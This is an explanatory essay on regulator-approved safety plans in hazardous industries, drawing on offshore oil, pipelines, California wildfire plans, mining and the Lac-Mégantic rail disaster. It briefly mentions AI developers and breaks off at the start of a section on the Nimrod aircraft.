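# Safety Plans Written by Firms and Approved by Regulators: Whether They Work, and What Changes When the Firm Builds Frontier AI

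## What does it mean for a regulator to approve a safety plan the firm wrote?

In many hazardous industries, the law requires a firm to write its own safety plan, stating its hazards and what it will do about them. A government regulator then examines the plan and, in the stricter regimes, decides whether the firm may operate. The British offshore oil industry has worked this way since the early 1990s, and versions of the system exist for food processing, chemical plants, mines and railways. Scholars call this management-based regulation. The rules require a firm to analyse its risks, write a plan and usually follow it, without prescribing the technique it must use or the result it must reach. Several governments have recently extended a weaker form of this regulation to the companies that train the most capable AI models. Most of these companies must publish or submit a plan, but no official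 has to approve it.

Approval is a regulator's formal decision that a plan meets the legal requirements, and a firm usually needs it before it may start or continue an activity. How much weight an approval deserves depends on what the officials knew when they gave it.

### The life of a plan

The firm starts by analysing its hazards. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes how American meat and poultry plants do this under a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). The plant draws a flow chart of every stage after the food arrives, lists what could go wrong at each, and marks the "critical control points" where it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. The firm holds nearly all the information at this step. Officials may know the industry well, but the firm knows its own machines, staff and ingredients, and it decides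 what goes on the list. Coglianese and Lazer point out that the hazards only an insider could spot are often the ones the insider can leave out with the least risk of being caught.

Next the firm writes the plan. For each control point, it sets a limit, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and states how often staff will check it and what they will do when a reading falls outside it. The regulator influences this step mostly by listing the subjects a plan must cover, and these lists vary a good deal. Massachusetts asks firms that use toxic chemicals for little more than a "comprehensive economic and technical evaluation" of ways to use less. The US Environmental Protection Agency lists eight subjects that a chemical plant's operating procedures must address, from initial startup to equipment inspections. If the criteria are vague, inspectors have no fair way to call a plan inadequate, but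 very exact criteria remove the flexibility that was the reason for letting firms write the plans.

In some regimes, the firm then submits the document to the regulator. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) describes the offshore sequence in its guide to the 2005 regulations. An operator notifies HSE of a new production installation early in the design stage and later submits a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. HSE must accept the case before the installation can operate, so "acceptance", the British term, works as an approval. After submission, the regulator has what the firm wrote down, which may be much less than what the firm knows.

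Next, the regulator reviews the plan and decides whether to approve it. British assessors compare the safety case with published principles, as HSE's *Safety Cases* sets out. They raise issues with the operator, who answers them. Under the internal procedure in the Offshore Major Accident Regulator's *Framework Diagram* (2022), a manager tracks this exchange against milestones. If an answer is late or inadequate, the manager considers moving the decision date, which also requires the operator's agreement. This kind of approval therefore follows a negotiation over a text. The review is a desk review if the assessors rely on the text without inspecting the site or the work.

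Once the regulator approves the plan, the firm carries it out and again holds the information and makes the decisions. Supervisors and shift workers choose, hour by hour, whether to follow the plan. A government inspector, an outside auditor whom the firm selects and pays, or the firm's own audit staff then checks whether they did. Coglianese and Lazer found that, around 2000, American government inspectors were in meat plants continuously but visited fish processors about once a year. An inspector who visits occasionally can confirm that a firm has bought a refrigerator, but learns much less about whether staff clean the surfaces on other days, and has to rely on the firm's records for those.

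Revision is the last step before the cycle repeats. The firm has the duty to reopen the plan because it is the first to learn when equipment ages or processes change. British operators submit material changes and periodic thorough reviews of their safety cases, and an operator who moves a production installation to a new location must submit a revised case for acceptance, according to Oil & Gas UK's *Environmental Component of the Safety Case*. American chemical plants certify their operating procedures every year and audit their own compliance every three years. The regulator makes the decision at one step in the cycle, but at nearly every other step the firm both has the information and makes the choices, subject to whatever checking the regulator has the resources to do.

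### Why regulate planning at all

Coglianese and Lazer offer the standard justification for handing so much to the regulated firm. They divide what any organisation does into planning, acting and output, and sort regulations by the stage at which government steps in. What they call technology-based regulation governs the firm's actions, such as by ordering it to fit a certain filter. Performance-based regulation governs output, such as by capping what leaves the chimney. An order to study one's own pollution and write a plan for reducing it governs planning.

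A cap on results works well when government can measure the results cheaply. A requirement to use a given technology works well when firms are similar and their methods change slowly, because one prescription then suits nearly all of them. The case for planning rules is strongest when neither condition holds. Food safety is one such field. Inspectors cannot see or smell microbes, and laboratory results may arrive after the meat has left the plant. Firms also differ widely. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) observed that no two juice processors have the same source of materials, the same technique, or identical facilities. Chemical safety is another such field, since accidents are rare and no laboratory test can show that a plant handles its chemicals safely.

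This is an argument by elimination. Coglianese and Lazer admit that if results are hard to measure and no single method suits every firm, officials will also have trouble telling good management from bad.

They then ask what the law has to compel, and use a small model to answer. Let *C* be the cost of planning and *M* the net payoff to the firm from carrying out its plan. The firm learns *M* only by planning; beforehand it has an expectation, *E(M)*. Let *P₁* be the expected penalty for not planning and *P₂* the expected penalty for planning and then doing nothing. Without any penalties, a firm plans if *E(M)* − *C* is above zero and acts on the plan if *M* is above zero. Four cases follow:

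- Both are positive. The firm plans and acts of its own accord, and the state can leave the matter to voluntary schemes.
- *E(M)* − *C* is negative but *M* turns out positive. The firm would not have bothered to look, but it likes what it finds. The law needs only *P₁*.
- *E(M)* − *C* is positive but *M* turns out negative. The firm plans willingly and then finds that acting costs more than it gains. The law needs *P₂*.
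- Both are negative, and the law needs both penalties. Coglianese and Lazer think this the most common case.

The Massachusetts toxics law rests on the second case. It requires firms to write a plan but not to carry it out. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. This is encouraging, but the figure is self-reported and could include facilities that carried out only a few of their projects.

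Requiring the firm to act on its plan is not enough either. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a saving of $1 million, and otherwise nothing. Its expected gain, *E(M)*, is $100,000, so it will plan if planning costs less than that. Now suppose the regulator can enforce whatever the firm finds, and there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover a measure that costs the firm $2 million and benefits only the public. *E(M)* drops to minus $100,000, and the firm is better off not planning. If the law makes it plan anyway, it has a reason to search poorly and write a plan that costs little to follow. This is a reason to have someone outside the firm judge what the plan contains.

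The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) offers a later and broader scheme. The American pipeline safety regulator had asked for a comparison of "prescriptive" and "performance-based" rules, but the expert committee concluded that these labels caused much of the confusion and replaced them with two distinctions. A rule can require a means or an end, and it can address one narrow contributor to a problem ("micro") or the whole problem ("macro").

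| | Rule on means | Rule on ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow (micro)** | Install a particular type of valve | Keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a certain level |
| **Broad (macro)** | Analyse threats and risks; set up and carry out a safety management programme | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards |

Safety plans belong in the lower left cell of the table. Regulators often call rules that require such plans performance-based because they leave firms room to choose, but the National Academies committee pointed out that these rules require no performance, since a firm can comply in full without showing that it has fewer accidents. The rules are based on the assumption that steady attention to risk makes a catastrophe less likely, "even if that reduction may not be provable empirically". The committee said they need a regulator able to enforce and motivate compliance, and firms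 able to do the analysis. It also complained that claims about the merits of each type of regulation were too often anecdotal. Coglianese sat on the committee and the table adapts his earlier work, so the committee's scheme is not independent support for the 2003 theory.

### From publication to approval

Planning rules also differ in how involved the regulator is with the plan. Under the weakest rules, the firm must publish its plan, and readers judge it for themselves. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 imposes this kind of duty on large AI developers.

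Requiring a firm to file is stricter than only requiring it to write a plan, because an agency receives something. Under Massachusetts's toxics law, firms send planning reports to the state, but the plans themselves stay confidential. A state-authorised planner must certify each plan, which provides some outside scrutiny, though the firm chooses and pays the planner.

Stronger again is review without approval. An American meat plant needs no permission for its HACCP plan before it starts work, but federal inspectors may read the plan and every record connected with it, and can later find the plant in violation if the plan falls short. (The plant does not strictly submit anything. The reviewer comes to the document.)

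When a regime requires approval, the firm cannot proceed until the regulator accepts its plan. The British offshore regime works this way, and so did Canadian fish processing when Coglianese and Lazer wrote. American fish processors used the same HACCP method without preapproval, which Coglianese and Lazer attribute to Canada's regulator being able to afford to read plans in advance when the FDA could not. They see good reasons for a regulator to review plans early, for example when the criteria for an acceptable plan are unclear or when firms might treat planning as a paper exercise. But reading thousands of plans is expensive, and it does not reduce the number of inspections the agency must do later. Whether a regime requires approval may therefore reflect the regulator's budget as much as the danger.

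Approval does not by itself make a plan more binding. American meat plants must follow plans that nobody has approved, and a legislature could require approval of a plan without setting a serious penalty for ignoring it.

### Enforced self-regulation

*Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) is an early and unusually complete account of rules that firms write and the state approves. Braithwaite, a criminologist at the Australian Institute of Criminology, thought governments would never have enough inspectors to control corporate crime, and he argued that companies could inspect themselves better. At one Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, he found that three inspectors from headquarters came unannounced twice a year and stayed for more than a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, on a date the staff knew in advance.

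That is a single plant, and Braithwaite was describing the more reputable companies in the industry. He did not assume that companies able to police themselves would be willing to. He wrote that firms left to themselves would stop the violations that cost them money and tend to ignore recommendations that were expensive to follow. So he proposed that government compel each company to write rules for its own circumstances. An agency would hear from citizens' groups, then approve the rules or send them back as too lenient. The company would pay for an internal compliance group to enforce the rules, and government inspectors would mainly audit that group's independence and toughness. If managers overruled the group, its director would have to tell the agency or face criminal liability. Breaking the approved rules would be an offence.

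Two of his qualifications have held up well. First, the legislature needs to set a minimum standard below which the agency may not approve any plan. For coal mines, he suggested refusing any company rules that did not promise better safety than the existing statute. Second, firms too small to afford a compliance group would still need ordinary government inspection. He also recorded how much public comment can delay approval. In 1973, the US Atomic Energy Commission took an average of six months to approve a nuclear construction permit when only the applicant took part, and 29 months when an outside party had full standing.

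### Piper Alpha and the safety case

The best-known approval regime grew out of a disaster. On 6 July 1988 an explosion in the gas compression module of Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform that the company Occidental operated, set off a series of fires that destroyed the installation and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. John Wakeham, the energy secretary, presented the findings to the House of Commons on 12 November 1990, and Hansard (1990), the parliamentary record, has his statement. Cullen traced the disaster to failures of communication and weak management control. Government inspectors had visited the platform regularly and had found deficiencies, some of which led to successful prosecutions. In Cullen's view they had paid too little attention to how Occidental managed safety. (Frank Dobson, for the opposition, claimed that the department had eight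 full-time field inspectors for 217 installations. Wakeham answered that the number of inspectors had doubled since 1980, to 60.)

Barrell (1992) recounts that the government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations. The main one was the safety case. Each operator would have to assess its installation and show the regulator that its safety management system was adequate, that it controlled the major hazards, and that people on board had a temporary refuge and a way to escape. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991), inspectors had enforced the same rigid regulations on every installation, but now operators had to find the hazards on their own platforms and demonstrate that they could work safely. A safety case therefore goes further than a plan, which lists what the firm will do, because the operator must also argue that doing it will be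 enough.

The idea had a partial precedent in Britain's Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations of 1984, which Cullen's report evaluated in its chapter on safety assessment. The first offshore safety case regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, according to HSE's evaluation of them, and Britain replaced them in 2005 and again in 2015.

### Whether the plan is good and whether anyone follows it

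Cullen did not expect the regulator's acceptance of a plan to be enough. Wakeham told the Commons that safety measures had to be "not only adopted, but consistently put into practice", and that operators would therefore audit themselves regularly while the regulator audited their audits. Calling a plan "approved" conflates whether it is good with whether it is followed.

Judging whether a plan is good and checking whether staff follow it require different evidence and skills. To judge the plan, an official needs to understand the hazards and recognize what the firm may have left out. To check whether staff follow it, someone has to see the work itself or records the firm could not have manipulated. A regulator may be equipped for only one of these tasks. In the early 2000s, American meat inspectors were in the plants continuously and could check whether workers followed the HACCP plan, but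 Coglianese and Lazer, citing a congressional audit, report that the inspectors lacked the expertise to evaluate its design. Officials who approve plans at a desk have the opposite problem. When they accept the safety case for a new oil platform before production starts, they can judge only whether the plan is good, because nobody has yet had the chance to follow it.

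## How does a weak plan get approved?

Officials who review a plan only on paper often don't even find out whether it is good. They may confirm that it covers every required subject without asking whether the measures would work. One or two people may have to read hundreds of plans. Reviewers may take the firm's word on its hazards, or overlook passages that the firm copied from a plan for another place. Sometimes they see that a plan is weak but approve it anyway, because a refusal would have serious consequences, and then attach conditions that no one enforces. Three American cases show how this happens. Regulators had formally approved the plans for an offshore oil well, a pipeline and a group of electricity companies.

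### BP and the Gulf of Mexico

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 crew members. The rig sank, and the well caused the largest offshore oil spill in American history. BP had submitted a regional oil spill response plan to the Department of the Interior as part of the process to begin drilling, and the department's offshore regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had approved it.

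A watchdog group uncovered BP's plan after the explosion. *Remember the Gulf Walrus! One Big Lesson from the BP Oil Spill*, published by the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, lists what was missing. BP had no plan for a failed blowout preventer (the valves that should seal a well when it goes out of control), oil reaching the coast, or oil-soaked turtles and birds. The "Sensitive Biological Resources" it listed included sea otters and walruses, neither of which lives in the Gulf.

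Walruses live in the Arctic, so whoever compiled the list probably took it from a document about northern waters. The mistake would have done little harm in a spill, but it suggests that officials checked that the plan had a wildlife section without reading the entries, since anyone who read them would have had to ask where they came from. It was far more serious that the plan did not cover a failed blowout preventer, which can turn a drilling accident into an uncontrolled spill.

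The Coast Guard review of the response reached a similar but more general conclusion. It found that the national system had dealt effectively with about 1,500 spills a year since Congress created it in 1990, but that this spill exposed deficiencies in planning for an uncontrolled offshore release. Routine success gives a reviewer little reason to doubt the worst-case part of a plan, which is almost never tested.

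The National Commission that investigated the disaster concluded that neither industry nor government was prepared to contain a deepwater blowout, according to a summary by ARCUS, an Arctic research consortium. The commission also found that funding for the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw the industry, had stayed flat through two decades of dramatic growth in deepwater drilling.

### Enbridge and the two-week review

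The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), the US federal pipeline regulator, approved Enbridge's spill response plan 101 days before one of the company's oil pipelines ruptured in a wetland at Marshall, Michigan, on 25 July 2010. Staff in Enbridge's control room in Edmonton, Canada, failed to recognise the rupture for more than 17 hours and twice restarted the pumps. About 843,000 gallons of crude oil escaped, and two years later the clean-up had cost more than $767 million.

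The National Transportation Safety Board's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) describes how PHMSA reviewed Enbridge's spill response plan. PHMSA required each operator to assess its own plan with a 16-element questionnaire. On 1 April 2010 Enbridge affirmed that its plan identified enough equipment and trained people for a worst-case spill, and suitable recovery strategies for each response zone. A PHMSA environmental planning officer reviewed the plan and the questionnaire and asked for nothing further. On 15 April the officer sent Enbridge a letter that said PHMSA had approved the plan and cited no deficiencies.

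The questionnaire covered the right subjects, including whether a company has enough equipment for its worst spill, but PHMSA put the question to Enbridge and accepted its answer. It did so again that summer. On 23 June, prompted by the BP disaster, PHMSA advised pipeline operators to check within 30 days that their plans were adequate for a worst-case spill. On 21 July, four days before the pipeline broke, Enbridge replied that its plan was complete and appropriate for such a spill.

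Some of the plan's weaknesses were visible in its text. When officials from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) consulted it at the start of the clean-up, they found no information about responding to a spill at any particular location. The plan also acknowledged that booms, the floating barriers that crews use to hold back oil, are ineffective in fast currents, in shallow water and along steep banks. A reviewer could have asked in April what Enbridge would use in those conditions instead. Talmadge Creek, which carried the oil towards the Kalamazoo River, was small and running fast, and the first crews had brought mostly booms. They needed underflow dams, which are simple structures of pipe or plywood that hold back floating oil while water passes beneath. Enbridge's response inventory did not include the materials, so the crews built their first dam from surplus pipe that happened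 to be in a company yard.

The NTSB concluded that PHMSA's limited oversight "led to the approval of a deficient facility response plan". It also blamed PHMSA for giving operators too little guidance on what a plan should contain, which left PHMSA's reviewers without a clear standard. PHMSA's planning officer told investigators that reviewers relied on professional experience and judgment.

Staffing was part of the problem. After the spill, PHMSA asked the Volpe Center, a research arm of the Department of Transportation, to compare how federal agencies reviewed spill plans. NTSB reproduced these figures from Volpe's draft:

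| | PHMSA | EPA | Coast Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plans** | 450 | 500 in Region 5; 1,500 in Region 6 | 3,000 for vessels; hundreds for facilities |
| **Staff involved in review** | 1.5 | 35 in Region 5; 5 in Region 6 | 21 at headquarters; hundreds in the field |
| **Checklist review for completeness** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Second review by a more senior person** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Drills or exercises to verify plans** | No | Yes | Yes |

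PHMSA had 300 plans for each member of staff, but on these figures EPA's Region 6 had the same ratio, so the ratio alone does not seem to explain why PHMSA approved weak plans. (Elsewhere NTSB gives a slightly different count for Region 6, with 22 on-scene coordinators in addition to the five reviewers, so that office probably had more help than the table shows.) All three agencies used a checklist to confirm that each required element was present. At EPA and the Coast Guard, a senior colleague then read the plan again, and staff later visited sites and ran exercises. At PHMSA, until June 2010, one officer both reviewed and approved the plans, and Volpe found that the agency did no on-site audits. More reviewers would have given each plan more time, but PHMSA also needed someone to check the reviewer and a source of information besides the company.

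PHMSA cited its budget and the limits of its legal duty. In its 2012 budget request, it asked for eight more people and over $1 million for oil spill work in the field, but the final budget left them out. A later Department of Transportation audit confirmed that the law required PHMSA to review and approve plans but not to test them with exercises, though it could choose to. The audit also found a large backlog of plans awaiting review, which PHMSA had since cleared. By fiscal year 2016, PHMSA had the equivalent of 7.5 full-time staff on the work. If the number of plans had not changed, each reviewer then had about 60 instead of 300. That makes careful reading possible, but clearing the backlog is little evidence of how thorough the reviews were.

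### California and the conditional approval

California's reviewers read electricity companies' wildfire plans and recorded in detail what was wrong with them. Since 2015, power lines have caused six of the state's 20 most destructive wildfires, and the law requires the companies to submit wildfire mitigation plans for approval. A plan describes how the company will reduce the risk of its equipment starting a fire, for example by trimming trees, inspecting towers, insulating bare wires or moving lines underground. The office that reviews the plans began in 2020 as a division of the California Public Utilities Commission and became a separate agency, the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, in July 2021. In January 2022 it had 30 employees and oversaw six companies that together had more than 47,000.

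The California State Auditor's *Electrical System Safety* (2022) reviewed how the office handled the 2020 plans of the three largest companies, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), Southern California Edison, and San Diego Gas and Electric. The office had found at least one "Class A" deficiency, its most serious grade, in every plan. None of the three companies had shown how it used its risk models to make decisions, so none could show that it was working first on the most dangerous parts of its network. The order of work matters because the six companies had nearly 40,000 miles of bare wire in areas of high fire threat and reported improving only 1,540 miles of line in 2020.

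The office gave all three plans a "conditional approval", a term that the statute on mitigation plans does not define. The condition was that each company file a remedial plan explaining how it would fix the deficiencies. The office found all three remedial plans insufficient, but the approvals remained in effect. Its director told the auditor that a conditional approval counted as an approval under state law and did not depend on the office's analysis of the remedial plans.

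Approval was also worth a good deal of money. An approved plan is one of seven requirements for a safety certification, which affects how much a company owes after a fire. In 2019, California set up a Wildfire Fund, with a target of about $21 billion, to help pay claims when a utility's equipment starts a fire. When a certified company draws on the fund, the law presumes that it acted reasonably. If the Public Utilities Commission later decides otherwise, the amount the company must repay is normally capped, whereas an uncertified company must repay everything. Refusing a plan would have put that protection at risk for companies that supply most of the state, and one purpose of the fund was to keep them creditworthy. The auditor did not show that this influenced the reviewers, but any regulator in that position would find it hard to refuse a plan.

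The deficiencies mattered, at least at PG&E. In June 2020 the office conditionally approved the company's plan but noted that it lacked detail on where clearing vegetation was most necessary. In February 2021 the office's own audit found that PG&E had done its enhanced clearing in 2020 mainly in areas of lower fire risk. This is unusually direct evidence that a gap in a plan can predict a failure in the field. But it comes from one company with a poor record, and the auditor offered no similar evidence about where Edison or San Diego Gas and Electric did their work.

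### The case for approving a flawed plan

For 2021, the office began sorting problems into "critical issues", which a company must address before approval, and lesser deficiencies, which can wait for a later plan. When it finds a critical issue, it sends a revision notice. PG&E received one in 2021 for failing to explain its new risk model, and the office judged the revised model significantly more robust. This is a clear improvement on asking for repairs after approval. But one example in the procedures of a deficiency that could wait was a company saying little about how it uses risk scores to decide which lines to strengthen. In September 2021 the office approved PG&E's plan even though the company had not shown that it was properly prioritising line replacement and strengthening.

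The auditor recommended making this kind of prioritisation a critical issue. The office objected strongly, and its reply, printed with the audit, is a serious defence of approving imperfect plans. The office argued that wildfire risk modelling was new and changing quickly, and that insisting on a standard no company had yet reached would force it to deny plans for years. Without an approved plan, it said, a company has made no promises that the regulator can hold it to, and cannot carry out the improvements it has proposed. The office therefore asked whether each plan was better than the last, approved it if the progress was sufficient, and told the company what to improve next.

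In reply, the auditor said it had never asked for a "gold standard", only for enough detail about where the work would happen. If a plan does not say what the work is and where it will happen, nobody can later determine whether the company did it. This argument seems stronger, because the office wanted approved plans so that it could hold companies to them, and it cannot hold a company to a vague plan. Another drawback of comparing each plan with the previous one is that a company that starts from a very low level can improve every year and still have a poor plan. Braithwaite's legal minimum was a way to prevent this.

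The office had a stronger case when it came to its legal powers. State law required it to issue a safety certification to any company that met the seven requirements, and carrying out the previous plan was not one of them. In the letter granting PG&E's 2020 certification, the office noted a court-appointed monitor's concerns about the company's work but said that PG&E had met the statutory minimum. The office also argued that it "should not and cannot" reject a new plan because a company had failed to follow the old one, and the auditor agreed. The auditor recommended that the legislature change the law so that a company would need a favourable assessment of its most recently reviewed plan before it could receive a certification. The office also opposed this change. It said that the certification gave companies an incentive to invest and helped them raise capital more cheaply, and that the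 assessment would be two or three years old. As of 21 October 2022, the legislature had not acted on the recommendation, according to the California State Auditor's *Report 2021-117 Recommendation Responses*.

The office also did not adopt the recommendation on prioritisation. The California State Auditor's *Report 2021-117 Recommendation 6 Responses* contains four identical replies from the office, dated May 2022, September 2022, March 2023 and March 2024. The office wrote that its process already directed work to the areas of highest risk, and that a fixed rule would prevent its experts from using their judgment. The auditor answered that the office's own reviews contradicted the first claim, and recorded the outcome as "Will Not Implement".

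### The plans for 2026 to 2028

In January 2025, when the companies were due to prepare their next full three-year plans, the Eaton fire burned in Edison's service territory. Edison submitted its plan that May. Reuters (2025) reported that the company expected to spend $6.2 billion, install at least 440 more miles of covered wire and put nearly 260 miles of line underground.

The Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety was still using revision notices in 2025. Its log of reviews, *2026-28 Base Wildfire Mitigation Plans*, shows that PG&E received one on 27 June, followed by a draft decision in November and the final decision on 5 February 2026. As in 2021, PG&E had to answer the office's objections before it got a decision. The plan's three-year period had already begun when the final decision came, which illustrates the office's point about delay.

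The Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety also continued to approve plans while companies still had work to do. It approved San Diego Gas and Electric's plan on 3 February 2026 and noted that the company still had areas to work on (*Energy Safety Issues Approval of San Diego Gas and Electric’s 2026-2028 Wildfire*, 2026). It approved Edison's plan on 23 February, after 30 days of public comment, and credited the company with better strategies for strengthening its network and managing vegetation (*Energy Safety Issues Approval of Southern California Edison’s 2026-2028 Wildfire Mitigation Base*, 2026). The dates and the praise do not show whether the office demanded more of Edison because of the Eaton fire.

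In June 2026, less than four months after approving Edison's targets, the office let the company lower its targets for putting lines underground in all three years and raise its target for covered wire (Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, *Energy Safety Issues Decision Approving Southern California Edison’s Petition to Amend 2026-2028*, 2026). Edison had less money for the work than it had planned on after a decision in its general rate case, the proceeding in which the Public Utilities Commission sets what a utility may charge its customers. Since the office separated from the commission in 2021, it has approved the companies' plans, while the commission has decided how much they can collect to pay for them.

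## How does practice come apart from an approved plan?

Edison had to ask California's regulator before changing its targets, so the regulator learned that the company would put fewer miles of line underground. But regulators never hear of most departures from a plan. Staff may skip a check that takes too long, a company may modify its equipment without updating the plan, or managers may conceal what they are doing. Sociologists have studied such gaps between plans and practice since the 1970s, and official inquiries traced them in detail after the loss of a British military aircraft, a Canadian oil train and an American coal mine. Of these three, only the coal mine operated under a plan that an outside regulator had to approve.

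### Documents written for outsiders

The American sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the standard explanation in a 1977 article, *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argued that organisations adopt the same departments, procedures and plans, even when nobody can show that these improve the work, because governments, funders and professions expect them. A school or hospital with the expected structure looks legitimate, which brings it money and shields it from criticism. But following the structure to the letter can interfere with daily work, and dropping it would mean losing support, so many organisations keep it on paper and let staff work as they think best. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. They added that managers in such organisations avoid inspecting the work closely and assume in good faith that everyone is doing their job.

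When a law requires a safety plan, the firm has a reason to have one whether or not it makes anyone safer. If the regulator must approve the plan, the firm can't operate without it. Practice can then differ from the plan, which is called decoupling, even if nobody lies. The compliance office answers to the regulator, the night shift answers to a production manager, and the two may rarely talk. Decoupling theory is better at explaining why this gap can last for years than at predicting which firms will have one.

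Lee Clarke, another American sociologist, studied plans for events that nobody knows how to manage. *Mission Improbable* (1999) examines plans for cleaning up very large oil spills at sea, evacuating part of Long Island after an accident at the Shoreham nuclear plant, and protecting civilians in a nuclear war. Clarke called these plans "fantasy documents". The planners had no record of success to draw on, so they reasoned from emergencies they did understand, for example by treating a nuclear evacuation as similar to other evacuations. These comparisons made the plans look credible, and the plans reassured the public that someone was in control. Clarke did not think the planners were necessarily insincere.

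BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico is close to what Clarke described. It listed walruses, which don't live in the Gulf, and made no provision for a failed blowout preventer. Staff cannot carry out a plan like this, so an inspector who only checks whether they follow it will miss the problem. Someone also has to ask whether anyone has ever done what the firm promises.

### Plans that arrive from head office

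Many plans come from people who will never have to use them. After a train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people in 1999, a senior railway inspector told Lord Cullen's inquiry that hiring outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". Executives said they had been surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions were. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls this evidence because he had found the same problem in the armed forces, where some consultants wrote safety cases for types of equipment they had never seen.

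The fullest study of what happens on site is Gunningham and Sinclair's *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation* (2009). They spent two days at each of 13 Australian mines belonging to two companies, which they call Minerals Inc and Coal Company. They interviewed 151 managers and workers at the mines, in private, and 12 people at corporate level. They also ranked the five Minerals Inc mines by combining five years of injury figures and internal audit scores, giving more weight to recent years. All five worked under the same corporate safety standards and audits, yet the worst performed about half as well as the best. A ranking of the eight Coal Company mines showed a similar spread.

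Gunningham and Sinclair linked poor results most strongly to mistrust between workers and managers, which was very high at the three lower-ranked Minerals Inc mines and much lower at the two better ones. Miners who distrusted their managers reported fewer incidents because they feared punishment, and they saw the procedures as protection for management. The lowest-ranking supervisors, called deputies, had to put the system into practice underground, where senior managers seldom went. Deputies came from the crews and spent their shifts with them. Several said a superior had humiliated them after they put safety ahead of production, and one said he would not let it happen again. Many middle managers saw the system as paperwork and let overdue safety tasks pile up.

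Workers at one Coal Company mine had to complete a written safety analysis card at the start of each shift and before each new job, but they said that managers gave them no time to do it and got angry if they stopped work to write. Miners admitted that they took a week's worth of cards home and filled them in before the jobs had begun, so an auditor who counted the cards would have found nothing wrong. Gunningham and Sinclair call this practice ritualism, or going through the motions without believing that it will achieve anything. They found that it was the most common response to mistrust, divided loyalties, lack of commitment and a sense of powerlessness.

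The better mines had managers who answered complaints promptly, even when the answer was no, and who gave crews a say in how the rules applied to them. At one, the manager had shut down production at great expense to deal with a safety problem. Crews elsewhere resented a programme of observing each other's behaviour, but miners at another of the better mines took it up because management had involved a respected group of miners early on.

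This evidence is limited because the companies helped choose the sites, the ranking relied partly on audit scores, and accidents may cause mistrust as well as result from it. Australian mining also has an unusually bitter history of strikes and disasters, and Gunningham and Sinclair say they cannot tell how far their findings apply elsewhere. The standards at Minerals Inc were the company's own and went beyond the law, so the study is more about planning rules in general than about government approval. But carelessness at head office is an unlikely explanation for the failures at Minerals Inc, since its managers had spent heavily on the system and wanted it to work.

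### Shortcuts and the Lac-Mégantic train

Departures from a plan often begin with a small shortcut. A worker leaves out a step to save time and nothing bad happens, so leaving it out soon becomes the usual way to do the job. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in her study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Experience is a poor guide to rare accidents. If a shortcut causes a disaster once in every 1,000 uses, a crew has about a 90% chance of taking it 100 times without a disaster.

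On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer for the Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway (MMA), working alone, parked a train with 72 tank cars of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec. Early the next morning it rolled seven miles downhill and derailed in the centre of Lac-Mégantic. The fire and explosions killed 47 people.

MMA's rules called for at least nine hand brakes on a train of that length. The national operating rules also required a test to show that the hand brakes alone could hold the train. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*, the engineer set seven hand brakes and left the locomotives' air brakes on during the test, so the train only seemed secure. Later that night the lead locomotive caught fire and firefighters shut it down. With no engine running to supply air, air slowly leaked from the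 brakes until the train began to move.

The board calculated that the engineer would have had to set at least 17 hand brakes, and possibly as many as 26, to hold the train with hand brakes alone. MMA's minimum was nine, so an engineer who followed it would still have left the train insecure, and only a proper test would have shown him that. To understand the accident, investigators had to examine both the weak written rule and the practice that fell short of it.

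Pressure to keep trains running contributed to the fire. Eight months earlier, MMA had repaired the locomotive's engine with an epoxy-like material that was not strong enough, because a standard repair would have been slow and expensive.

Transport Canada, the regulator, had seen many of the warning signs. Its Quebec office had considered MMA a higher-risk company for several years, and its inspectors had found problems with how the railway secured trains. MMA usually corrected these problems, but they came back. In 2002 it had written a safety management system, an organisation-wide plan for finding and controlling risks, but it did not start to put the plan into effect until 2010, the year Transport Canada first audited it. The system still did not work well in 2013. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* records that Transport Canada inspected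 the tank cars on the morning before the disaster and found minor defects on two of them. This inspection took place in a railway yard, so it could not show how the engineer would park the train that night.

Canadian law required railways to have a safety management system but not to get it approved. Insurance Journal's *Canada Railway Audit ‘Inadequate’ before Lac-Mégantic Disaster* (2014) quotes Wendy Tadros, who chaired the Transportation Safety Board, as saying that Transport Canada had concentrated on whether railways had a system, "not how they were using it". Her board asked for deeper and more frequent audits. It also suggested that Transport Canada consider a process to approve and monitor railways' plans for one-person crews, though it could not conclude that a second person would have prevented the accident. Approval would have given officials an occasion to question the minimum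 of nine brakes, but it would have done little about the test unless someone had gone to Nantes to watch it.

### The Nimrod and its safety case

A plan can also go out of date while everyone still follows it. The firm may add a machine, or keep an old one running longer than its designers intended, without updating the analysis. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* lists missing or neglected procedures for managing change among the weaknesses of safety management in that industry.

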